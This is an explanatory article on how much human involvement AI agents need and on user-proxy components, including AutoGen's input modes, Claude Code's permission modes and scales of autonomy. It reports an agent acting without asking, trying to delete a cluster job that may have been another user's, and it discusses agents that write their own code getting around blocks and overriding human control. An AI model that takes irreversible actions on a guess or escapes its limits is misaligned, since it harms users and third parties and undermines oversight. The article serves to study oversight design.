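# How much human involvement AI agents need, and the ethics of agents that stand in for their users

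## What human involvement and user proxies mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on files, accounts or other people. It uses the result of each action to choose the next step, often while its user is busy with something else, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Human involvement is the part of this work that people still do, whether they supply facts and preferences, allow or refuse particular actions, or check what the agent did. Many agent systems also contain a user proxy, software that takes the user's place. Some proxies answer the agent's requests for permission, and others deal with airlines, colleagues or other agents in the user's name.

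How much human involvement an agent needs is partly a practical matter, because every question the agent asks takes up someone's time. It is also an ethical matter, because an agent that acts on a wrong guess can lose its user's money or mislead a stranger.

Researchers and companies define agents in slightly different ways. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count any software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a narrower definition, in which the model must decide for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise concentrates on systems that plan as well as act. Planning makes human involvement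 hard to arrange because a developer who gives the system a goal instead of a script doesn't know in advance where the risky step will fall.

### The agent's loop and the trip example

An agent works in a loop. Anthropic describes it as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes or needs input from a person. The model only proposes actions, and a surrounding program runs the tools and keeps the loop going. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this program the harness.

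A developer can make an agent pause for the user by writing a rule into the harness, such as requiring the user's confirmation before any expense claim is submitted, or by training the model to stop when it is unsure. Anthropic illustrates the second approach with an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The employer's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

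The example throughout is a similar errand, in which a user tells an agent to rebook a conference trip. The agent reads the user's mail to find the dates and the existing booking, compares flights and chooses a fare. It cancels the old, non-refundable $300 ticket and writes to the organiser with the new arrival time.

The four steps differ in how far the user can undo them. Reading the mail leaves the mailbox unchanged, although it exposes private messages to the agent. The user can change the choice of fare until the agent pays. The cancellation is final, so if the user wanted to keep that flight, the $300 is lost. The message to the organiser is final too. The agent can send a correction, but by the time it arrives the organiser may have moved the user's talk to another day. The organiser is also a third party, someone who is affected by an agent but neither runs it nor asked for its help.

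Irreversible steps like these make up a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. The figure is also a share of calls, not of whole tasks. Rebooking a trip may take dozens of calls, most of them harmless searches, and still include two that nobody can reverse.

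### Where a person can enter the loop

People can be involved before an agent acts, while it works, or afterwards. Before the agent starts, the user can decide which tools it may use, and can read and edit its plan. Just before a particular step, the system can show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse that action. During the work, the user can watch, answer questions, take over part of the task or interrupt. Afterwards, the user can check the result and try to undo anything that went wrong. Magentic-UI, a research system that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends for studying oversight, covers each stage with features for planning together, sharing the task, guarding certain actions and verifying the outcome.

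When an action can't be undone, human involvement is worth much less after it than before. If an agent permanently cancels a ticket and then asks whether that was all right, the user learns what happened but can no longer decide. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the related legal point that rollback, a standard remedy in software, may be impossible for such actions.

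Writing on this subject often refers to a human in the loop, who takes part in the system's operation, typically by approving steps, or a human on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the first expression to several fields. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents accidental harm; in debates on autonomous weapons, they authorise a grave action; and in machine learning, they provide corrections that become training data. The user of an AI agent now has all of these jobs while also wanting the task done. Mitchell and colleagues regard this double role of user and overseer as a central weakness of current designs.

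Both models also assume a recognisable moment for the person to act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that they were developed around systems whose decision cycles had identifiable points of intervention, whereas agents pursue goals by acting and do not ask permission at each step. Nothing in the loop itself marks the cancellation as the step to look at, so somebody has to mark it.

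Human involvement includes more than oversight, which Mitchell and colleagues define as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It also includes giving the agent facts it needs, as when a user says she cannot fly before noon. Without that information, even a flawless agent could book the wrong flight.

### Level, pattern and autonomy

The level of human involvement is how much of the deciding and doing is left to a person. The pattern of involvement is when, how often and under what conditions that person takes part. Both terms come from *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an open-source framework for building applications out of several agents that exchange messages. Developers using the framework can set how often and under what conditions it requests human input, and can let people skip a request.

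Two versions of the trip can have a similar level of user involvement but quite different patterns. In one, the user reads the whole plan, strikes out a flight with a tight connection and then leaves the agent alone. In the other, the agent starts at once and stops twice for the user, before it cancels the ticket and before it writes to the organiser. The user makes about as many decisions either way. The first pattern takes one sitting and suits a user who will be offline later, but it depends on the plan being accurate. The second shows the user the actual fare and message, but interrupts them twice at moments they did not choose.

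An agent can seek approval when certain conditions arise instead of at fixed points. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore's governance framework for agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits as triggers for approval. The $300 cancellation counts as irreversible regardless of the amount. It is much less clear whether an email to an organiser is high-stakes, so under this kind of rule someone still has to judge that.

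Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They describe that involvement through five roles a user can take, from operator to observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs. An agent that scores very well on tests still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised.

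Usage data give this some support. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it stopped. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that capability alone doesn't determine autonomy. This evidence is weak, because the product and its users were changing over the same months. Capability clearly matters too. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. So developers can limit a capable agent's autonomy, but people tend to give agents more of it as they improve.

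Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, provided that it issued the original request. This is reasonable for their purpose, which includes systems of many agents, but it means that an agent could consult its user at every step without any person taking part. An agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy in their sense with little human involvement, and user proxies are one way this can happen.

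### Two kinds of user proxy

A user-proxy component takes the user's place in an agent system and either passes on the user's answers or replaces them. In AutoGen, for example, an assistant agent that runs on a language model writes code and sends it to the "user proxy agent", which can ask a person for a reply and forward it. If the person gives none, the proxy runs the code and returns the output. A setting determines how often the proxy asks. In both cases, the assistant receives a message and continues.

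A user proxy can approve actions in place of a human, as well as run code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how, in that mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions before they run and allows or blocks them. A model with this job is a model reviewer. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans, so this kind of user proxy is now normal for many programmers.

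A representative agent deals with other people, firms or agents in the user's name. The rebooking agent becomes one when it writes to the organiser. If the message comes from the user's account with the user's signature, the organiser cannot tell that software wrote it. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, argues against letting agents pass as their users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports the foundation's framework, in which an agent acts explicitly on the user's behalf. The agent proves who it is and what the user has permitted, and it stays recognisable as an agent.

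One program can do both jobs, but they raise different concerns. When a component approves the cancellation in the user's place, the main question is whether the user would have agreed. If not, the user bears most of the loss. When a representative agent tells the organiser that the user will miss the opening session, the organiser also relies on that statement. The organiser never agreed to deal with a machine, so the user's consent does not settle whether this is fair to the organiser.

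### The question and its two costs

A user proxy makes it easy to involve a person but does not determine when a person should be involved. In an appendix on future work, Wu and colleagues warn that fully autonomous conversations between agents call for care, especially in high-risk applications. They add that AutoGen makes human involvement convenient, but that developers and stakeholders must still determine "the appropriate level and pattern of human involvement" for the technology to be used safely and ethically.

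For support, they cite Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated how likely it was that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or filled in the calendar itself. Horvitz wanted designers to weigh the harm of "potentially bothering a user needlessly" against the harm of poor guesses about what to do and when. LookOut's mistakes were easy to fix, since the user could edit or discard the entry. Agents that spend money and send messages involve the same tradeoff, but they can do much more harm by acting wrongly without asking.

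Asking the user takes time, and a fare may rise while the agent waits for an answer. Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. *Regulating AI Agents* raises the same objection to oversight in general.

When agents act without asking, their mistakes are often ordinary. In one incident from an internal log kept by Anthropic, a user told an agent "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. The agent was trying to help, but one question would have settled which job the user meant. An agent that finds two bookings in a mailbox could similarly guess and cancel the wrong one.

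Asking users for approval too often makes their answers worse, because they pay less attention after answering many prompts. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean they get very little practice in saying no.

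Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny, is a separate problem and can affect even the first prompt. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before they have formed their own, and an approval prompt always puts the agent's proposal first. A prompt before every flight search would waste the user's time and use up attention that the user needs for the prompt about the $300 ticket.

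## How a user-proxy component works

AutoGen's user proxy, the class UserProxyAgent, follows fixed rules, so we can trace exactly when a person can give input. Microsoft has stopped adding features to AutoGen, but AG2, a separate project that continues the original code, still publishes the class. Any user proxy needs a rule for when to ask the user and another for what to do if the user doesn't answer.

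### From message to reply

The process begins when another agent sends the proxy a message. In the trip example, this is the assistant that is rebooking the flight. Its message may contain code to run, a call to a tool, a question in plain English or a notice that the work is finished. The source code in AG2's *UserProxyAgent* then goes through these steps:

1. The proxy checks its input mode, which the developer has set to ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. It also checks whether the message meets a termination condition, for example that it contains the word "TERMINATE", which AutoGen's built-in assistant writes when it considers the task complete.
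2. If the mode calls for it, the proxy shows the person a prompt and waits.
3. If the person types "exit", the conversation ends. If they type anything else, the proxy sends those words to the assistant and does nothing more.
4. If nobody has typed anything and the conversation hasn't ended, the proxy makes an automatic reply. It carries out the tool call or runs the code, and sends back the result.

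When a message contains neither code nor a tool call, the proxy uses a language model to reply if it has one, according to Microsoft's *autogen.agentchat.conversable_agent*. Otherwise it sends a default reply, which is empty unless the developer writes one.

A counter tracks how many automatic replies the proxy has made in a row. The limit is 100 unless the developer changes it, and any typed answer resets the counter to zero. By default the code runs in a Docker container, which protects the user's files by separating the code from the rest of the computer. But if the code can log in to the airline's website, it can still cancel the $300 ticket, and the container can't undo that.

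### The three modes on the trip

Under ALWAYS, the proxy prompts the person for input at every message. Under TERMINATE, it does so only when a message meets the termination condition or the counter has reached its limit. Under NEVER, it doesn't prompt the person, and the conversation ends in either of those cases.

Suppose the assistant sends five messages, one for each step of the trip and one to say it has finished. With the default limit of 100, the proxy handles them as follows.

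| Assistant's message | ALWAYS | TERMINATE | NEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the mail | Asks | Runs the code | Runs the code |
| Code that compares fares | Asks | Runs the code | Runs the code |
| Code that cancels the $300 ticket | Asks | Runs the code | Runs the code |
| Code that emails the organiser | Asks | Runs the code | Runs the code |
| Notice that the task is complete | Asks | Asks | Ends the conversation |

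TERMINATE gives the user one prompt, and it comes after the ticket has gone and the organiser has the message.

A developer could lower the limit to two. The proxy would then run the first two pieces of code and ask the user before the cancellation. This works only because the cancellation comes third. If the assistant needs a second fare search, the prompt appears at that search instead. Suppose the user responds by typing that she prefers a morning flight. Her reply resets the counter, so the proxy runs the revised search and the cancellation without asking. Taking part more actively gives her less control over the cancellation, because if she had only pressed Enter, the counter would have stayed above the limit and the proxy would have asked again before cancelling.

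AG2 demonstrates TERMINATE with a number-guessing game and a limit of one automatic reply, so the person gets a turn after each one. Counting replies suits a game in which every move is much like the last, but on the trip, the limit applies regardless of what the next piece of code will do.

Even ALWAYS guarantees only one prompt per message, and a message can contain several decisions. If the assistant puts the cancellation and the email to the organiser into one message, a single press of Enter runs both. A worked example in AG2's *Human in the Loop* has a related weakness. A finance assistant approves ordinary payments and refers suspicious ones to a person. Its instructions count large amounts, unusual vendors and vague memos as suspicious. In the sample run, it referred a $12,000 reimbursement but approved $4,000 to a firm named CyberSins Ltd. The person was prompted as planned, but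 only about the payments the model had chosen to refer.

### An empty answer as permission

Under ALWAYS, the person can type feedback, type "exit", or press enter to "skip and use auto-reply". If the assistant's message contains the code that cancels the ticket, the automatic reply is to run it, so pressing enter without typing anything permits the cancellation.

If the user types "yes", the proxy sends the word to the assistant instead of running the code. The assistant then has to propose the cancellation again, and the user has to press Enter to run it. If the assistant had called a tool instead of writing code, it would receive the "yes" with the notice "USER INTERRUPTED".

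The program waits at the prompt until somebody presses Enter, so even a silent user has to be present. If the user walks away from the desk, the trip halts.

Whether pressing Enter counts as consent depends on what the person thinks it means. To consent to an action, someone must at least know what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse. A developer who is testing her own assistant, has read the code on the screen and knows how the proxy behaves meets both conditions. She agrees by pressing Enter, much as committee members agree by staying silent when the chair asks for objections.

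The case for treating an empty answer as approval is much weaker when the user did not build the system. In the prompt, the word for pressing Enter is "skip", which sounds like passing over a question, and there is no mention of running anything. At the end of a task, the same key closes the conversation. AutoGen also prints "NO HUMAN INPUT RECEIVED" after an empty answer, so the session's record would be evidence against a claim that the user had approved the cancellation. An empty answer from this user shows only that they did not object, which seems too little for a step nobody can reverse.

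In NEVER mode, nobody consents to any particular action. At most, somebody agreed beforehand to let the assistant act, and that person may have been the developer who chose the mode rather than the user whose ticket it is.

Developers can require an explicit yes before the proxy runs code, but they have to replace the function that collects the person's input, which AG2 allows, because the standard settings can't do this. A limit of zero stops an empty answer from running code, even under ALWAYS, but then the proxy runs no code at all.

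### When a language model answers for the user

The AutoGen paper and the class documentation appear to conflict on whether a model can reply in the user's place. Wu and colleagues write that switching to NEVER "enables LLM as a backend". AG2 describes model replies as off by default. Microsoft's *autogen.agentchat.user_proxy_agent*, an early version of the same documentation, does too, so the default is not a later change.

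The paper's sentence is right only for a proxy that has a model, because the input mode and the model are separate settings in the code. Switching to NEVER leaves the model setting at "false", and the function that would call a model then returns nothing, so the developer has to supply a model as well. Microsoft's *UserProxyAgent*, which covers the version for the .NET programming platform, includes this condition, stating that the proxy uses a model to generate a response "if provided".

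Once the proxy has a model, the model answers whenever nobody has typed anything and the message contains no code or tool call. If the assistant finds two bookings and asks which to cancel, under NEVER it receives an empty message with the default settings, but with a model behind the proxy it receives a choice made in the user's name by software that may know no more about the user's wishes than the assistant does. This can also happen under ALWAYS if the user presses Enter, meaning to deal with the question later.

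Wu and colleagues had the narrower purpose of simulating different use cases while testing an application. But other agents may not be able to tell what is answering them. In group conversations, a managing agent can use a short description of each participant to decide which one to call on. Under ALWAYS, the proxy's default description is "An attentive HUMAN user who can answer questions about the task", even if that user only ever presses Enter. Under NEVER, the default describes a computer terminal that only runs scripts, even if a model is answering questions through it.

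### From ALWAYS to NEVER

Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with ALWAYS even if they want the finished system to be more autonomous. Watching every step helps them judge the assistant, improve its instructions and find unusual cases. "Once confident with small-scale success", they should consider NEVER.

The first half of this advice is sound, but a small number of successes is poor evidence for removing the person. Suppose a developer runs the trip 20 times without a mistake. If the assistant fails on a proportion p of trips, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)^20, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 14%. The developer therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the assistant fails on one trip in eight. If each failure wastes a $300 ticket, that is an average loss of $37.50 per trip. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 clean runs, and those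 runs would have to resemble the trips that real users take.

The paper's results show that a few successes can be misleading. AutoGen solved one difficult problem, simplifying a fraction with square roots, in all three attempts, but its accuracy on the full test set of 5,000 mathematics problems was 69.48%. A system with that accuracy would get all three of three randomly chosen problems right about a third of the time. Current models are far more accurate, but three successes would be equally weak evidence about them.

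Success under ALWAYS may also depend on the person. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used that mode to let someone give hints on a geometry problem that none of the systems they compared had solved alone in three attempts. If a developer corrects the assistant during trial runs and counts those runs as successes, the results measure the developer and the assistant together. Only the runs in which the developer typed nothing are good evidence of how the assistant would do under NEVER.

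The advice makes more sense for the paper's own examples, many of which involve solving problems by running code, where a wrong answer does little harm. On the trip, 20 good runs might justify dropping the prompts for fare searches, since the user can search again, but not the prompt for the cancellation. AutoGen's modes don't allow this distinction, because each applies to every message regardless of its content.

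### How newer frameworks pause

AutoGen's development split in late 2024 into forks, or separately developed copies of the code, and Microsoft acknowledged "unfortunate confusion about forks" in *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks*. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced a successor, Agent Framework. VentureBeat reported that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches, but that Microsoft would not invest in new features for it. Microsoft released version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

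Agent Framework pauses the whole task when it needs to ask a person a question. According to Microsoft's guide for developers moving from AutoGen, a step in the workflow sends the request, and a separate function handles the response when it arrives. The framework can save the state of the work in the meantime, and if the program restarts, it sends the unanswered request again. The agent handling the trip could therefore stop before the cancellation and wait overnight for the user, although the new fare might have gone up by morning.

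In Microsoft's sample code, the work passes only if the answer is "approved". An empty answer sends it back for revision, which is the opposite of AutoGen's rule. This behavior is specific to the sample, and a developer could write the function to accept any answer.

*Human in the Loop* describes another way to pause in Apache Burr, a framework that builds applications out of named actions. The first run stops just before the action that needs a person's approval. A second run starts at that action and takes the person's decision as an explicit input.

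AG2 has added approval requirements for individual tools, which would let a developer require approval for the cancellation but not for the searches. If the developer requires approval but forgets to connect the agent to a person, the program raises an error. AG2's guidance also warns developers to handle refusals carefully, because careless code can let the operation continue after any answer other than a refusal, "including silence/default". The newer designs make it easier to wait for a real answer, but the developer still decides what counts as a real answer.

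### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, which determine what it may do without asking. Anthropic describes them as different tradeoffs between convenience and oversight.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder and other read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
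| plan | Reading and exploring in order to write a plan | Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
| auto | Routine actions, and others that the model reviewer allows | The model reviewer blocks them |
| dontAsk | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks about or refuses a few actions, such as certain dangerous deletions |

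Auto is now the default mode on every plan for interactive work in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can also add rules for particular tools, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including bypassPermissions.

Some of these controls have the same problem as AutoGen's Enter key. Shift+Tab normally changes the mode, but while a plan is awaiting approval, it approves the plan. A user can also approve a plan with an option that switches the session to auto mode, which removes most later prompts. The prompt for a single command may offer the same switch.

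The dontAsk mode has no counterpart in AutoGen. Like NEVER, it asks the user nothing, but it refuses whatever the user has not already allowed. When a script runs Claude Code with no user present and sets no mode, the session starts in Manual and also refuses any call that needs an approval it doesn't have. Designers can therefore choose how often a system asks separately from what it does without an answer. A travel agent under the dontAsk rule, with advance permission only to read mail and search fares, would find the new flight but fail at the cancellation. The errand would be unfinished, and the user's $300 ticket would still be valid.

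## Scales for describing how involved the user is

Engineers were describing how much work a machine leaves to its operator long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. The middle levels are the most relevant to agents. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. If the computer suggests cancelling the $300 ticket, a user who doesn't respond keeps the ticket at level five but loses it at level six.

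A single number for a whole task doesn't show which parts the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a task into four stages and rated the level of automation at each: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The trip agent could be rated high for reading the mail and comparing fares, but much lower for cancelling the ticket.

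Models of this kind are better at describing a system than at predicting what its operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another human-factors researcher, that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match real-life observations. For example, a developer who knows that a user can veto a cancellation still doesn't know how often the user will veto a bad cancellation.

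### Five roles for the user

The five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe correspond to five levels of autonomy, from level 1, the lowest, to level 5.

| Level and role | Who plans and acts | Controls the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user does, and the agent helps on request | A way to call on the agent, and to accept or reject its suggestions |
| 2. Collaborator | Both do, often at the same time | A plan the user can edit, a view of the agent's work, and a way to take over at any moment |
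| 3. Consultant | The agent does, but it asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Ways to comment, request changes and pause the agent, though perhaps not to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent does, and it contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission | A way to specify which actions need approval, to allow or refuse them, and to supply passwords |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | An activity log and an emergency off switch |

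As an operator, the traveller searches for flights herself. The agent might offer to summarise the fare conditions, but she makes the plan and cancels the old ticket. Feng and colleagues recommend this role for high-stakes work that takes expertise and for people who want to build a skill, neither of which usually applies to rebooking a flight.

As a collaborator, the user receives a draft plan and changes it directly. She might write to the organiser herself because they know each other, and leave the fare search to the agent. If the agent keeps searching from the wrong airport, she can take over the browser and finish the search.

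A user acting as a consultant does none of the searching. The agent asks whether she would rather arrive the evening before or pay less, and she can ask for changes to its plan, but only by message. The agent has to work out which questions she is well placed to answer and ask them early enough to use her answers. For example, it has to ask about arrival times before it buys the ticket.

As an approver, she specifies before the work starts that cancellations need her permission. The agent shows her its plan without waiting for comments. It picks a 9 a.m. flight and asks her to confirm it, whereas at level 3 it would have asked what time suited her. Feng and colleagues think this role suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, though they worry about users who approve without looking. They also point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. If she listed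 cancellations but forgot about emails, the agent decides whether she sees the message to the organiser before it goes out.

An observer can read the log and stop the agent, but she can't answer it or redirect it. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If she sees in the log that it has cancelled her flight and stops it before it buys a new ticket, she is left without a flight.

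Agents at the lower levels also stop when they are stuck or need permission, so moving from level 3 to level 4 keeps the prompt about the $300 ticket and removes the conversations before it. The user still decides whether to cancel, but she knows less about why the agent proposed cancelling.

Other scales would place the same agent differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare Feng and colleagues' levels with several others, including a four-level scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. On the OECD's scale, a system that proceeds only if a person approves has "low-action autonomy", the second-lowest level. Feng and colleagues put the approver role at the second-highest of their five levels. The OECD's scale concerns who decides on an action, while Feng and colleagues' scale also counts the planning the agent does before asking. A company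 could therefore accurately describe the same product as having either low or high autonomy.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. It can do this at any of the five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and computer environment. Only the user's role changes, depending on what the developer lets the agent do alone.

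They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on an agent's tools. A developer can therefore prevent a mistaken cancellation either by removing the tool that cancels bookings, which reduces the agent's agency, or by making the agent ask first, which reduces its autonomy. Without the tool, the agent can't cancel the wrong flight even if the user approves every prompt, but she has to cancel the right one herself.

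The separation is convincing for permission prompts but less so for the quality of the user's involvement. To consult a user well, an agent must notice, for instance, that two flights differ in a way this traveller would care about. A weak agent can nominally have the user as its consultant and still ask her the wrong questions. Feng and colleagues accept part of this, writing that powerful capabilities help agents at every level.

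### Finding the least involvement an agent needs

Most tests of agents measure how often they complete tasks alone, which reveals little about how they work with a user. Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user (a person or another AI system) helps the agent when it asks. The evaluator first sets a success rate that the agent must reach.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the required rate, it is at level 5.
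2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who gives the kind of help an approver would, such as allowing or refusing actions.
3. If it still falls short, the user gives more help in each round, first as a consultant, then as a collaborator and finally as an operator.
4. The user records all the help given, and the evaluator assigns a level from the record of the round in which the agent succeeded.

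Suppose an agent completes 72 of 100 test trips alone, 84 with an approver and 93 with a consultant. It is at level 3 if the evaluator requires a 90% success rate, but at level 4 if the evaluator requires only 80%. The level therefore depends on how much failure the evaluator will accept. A success rate also counts a search that found nothing the same as a wrongly cancelled ticket, so an evaluator would need a separate, stricter limit for irreversible steps.

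The procedure can require a lot of work, because placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and then adding or removing help. They intend the results to support certificates that cap how autonomously an agent may operate.

Assisted evaluation doesn't fit well with their own definition of autonomy. Suppose the developer releases the agent above with only a log and an off switch. The definition puts it at level 5, because nobody can take part, yet the test put it at level 3. The definition describes how much involvement the design allows, while the test measures how much the agent needs to succeed, which depends on its capability. Both are worth knowing, since an agent that needs a consultant but has only an observer is a cause for concern. The test may also underestimate the need, since a standby user who is paid to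 be attentive will probably give better help than a traveller answering between meetings.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents at the top of the scale and say that developers should always leave people some control. This is a more sweeping argument than Mitchell and Ghosh make in their 2026 paper on oversight with Passi. They reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and case studies, identified 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each one.

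Their own scale also has five levels, but it measures how much a model controls the way a program runs. At the bottom, the program only displays the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

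Mitchell and colleagues begin with the errors that language models make at every level. In a task with many steps, one error can lead to others. Wider access increases the damage an agent could do. For example, an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what functions exist and can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around such a block in a way they did not foresee, and could override human control. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomy can also make agents more helpful and efficient, but they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

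They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence for a human check before an irreversible act when the person has independent information. It is weaker evidence for an approval prompt that shows only the agent's account of what it is about to do.

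Feng and colleagues cite this argument in their introduction. Later, without referring to it, they explain why someone might still build a level 5 agent. They concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases but describe two exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work in which people demonstrably make the result worse, perhaps because the information is too complex for them to follow.

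A simulation that the agent can't leave is a predefined constraint, so an agent inside it isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. The closed environment is therefore hardly a point of disagreement. There is still the practical question of whether the environment really is closed, and their worry about agents that write their own code applies directly to it.

Harmful intervention is a better objection because it challenges the assumption that a person's involvement reduces risk. If users who correct an agent's analysis usually introduce errors, a developer has good reason to stop them from editing it. But that doesn't justify removing other controls, such as letting the user decide whether the agent may act on the analysis. The objection also needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the user, which exists for a calculation but mostly not for a trip. A traveller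 who rejects the cheapest flight because she dislikes early mornings hasn't made the result worse.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument has gaps too. They reason from the literature and do not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Even if risk rises at every level, that doesn't show that the top level is never worth it. To show that, they would have to compare the top level with the one below it for particular uses.

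Part of the dispute comes from two different definitions of full autonomy. An agent that rebooks flights with a fixed set of airline tools, and that users can stop only by switching it off, is at the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale but only the fourth level of Mitchell and colleagues'. The case against full autonomy therefore doesn't rule it out, although it can still lose the $300. A programming agent that writes new code but asks before running it is at level 4 for Feng and colleagues, but its code-writing matches the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but a program running under AutoGen's NEVER mode already fits Feng and colleagues' description of level 5. Anyone who wants to ban or permit full autonomy has to specify whether they mean the agent's power to create new functions or the user's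 inability to intervene.

### Whether one scale is enough

Even a clearly defined level combines several things that a user might want to set separately. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, distinguish four:

- Execution is how much of the task the AI system performs.
- Collaboration is how far the person stays involved in the process.
- Leadership is how far the AI system directs the work.
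- Authority is whether consequential actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override.

On the trip, the agent could lead the search and carry out every step while the user kept the final say over cancelling the old ticket. In another design, she could discuss flights with the agent for an hour, and it could then cancel the ticket without asking her. She is much more involved in the second design, but she has no say over the one step she can't reverse. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents at the lower levels also ask for permission. A real product's agent may not, and readers couldn't tell that from a description of its user as a collaborator.

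Wheeler and colleagues developed these distinctions from a survey, conducted between April and July 2026, of 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 evaluations. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

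Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Even for travel, only 21.1% of answers were "the entire amount". People also trusted an AI agent alone (3.02 on a five-point scale) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of a human and an AI system (3.43).

Wheeler and colleagues found no relationship between how much collaboration people expected on a task and how much automation they wanted, after adjusting for their other answers. A one-point rise in expected collaboration went with a change of 0.01 points in desired automation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same rise in trust went with an increase of 0.47 points, and in the wish for AI leadership with an increase of 0.20. If automation and collaboration were opposite ends of one scale, people who expected more collaboration should have wanted less automation,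 so the result supports treating the two separately. However, adjusting for trust and leadership may have hidden part of a relationship. Leadership looks less independent of automation, since people who wanted more of one also wanted more of the other.

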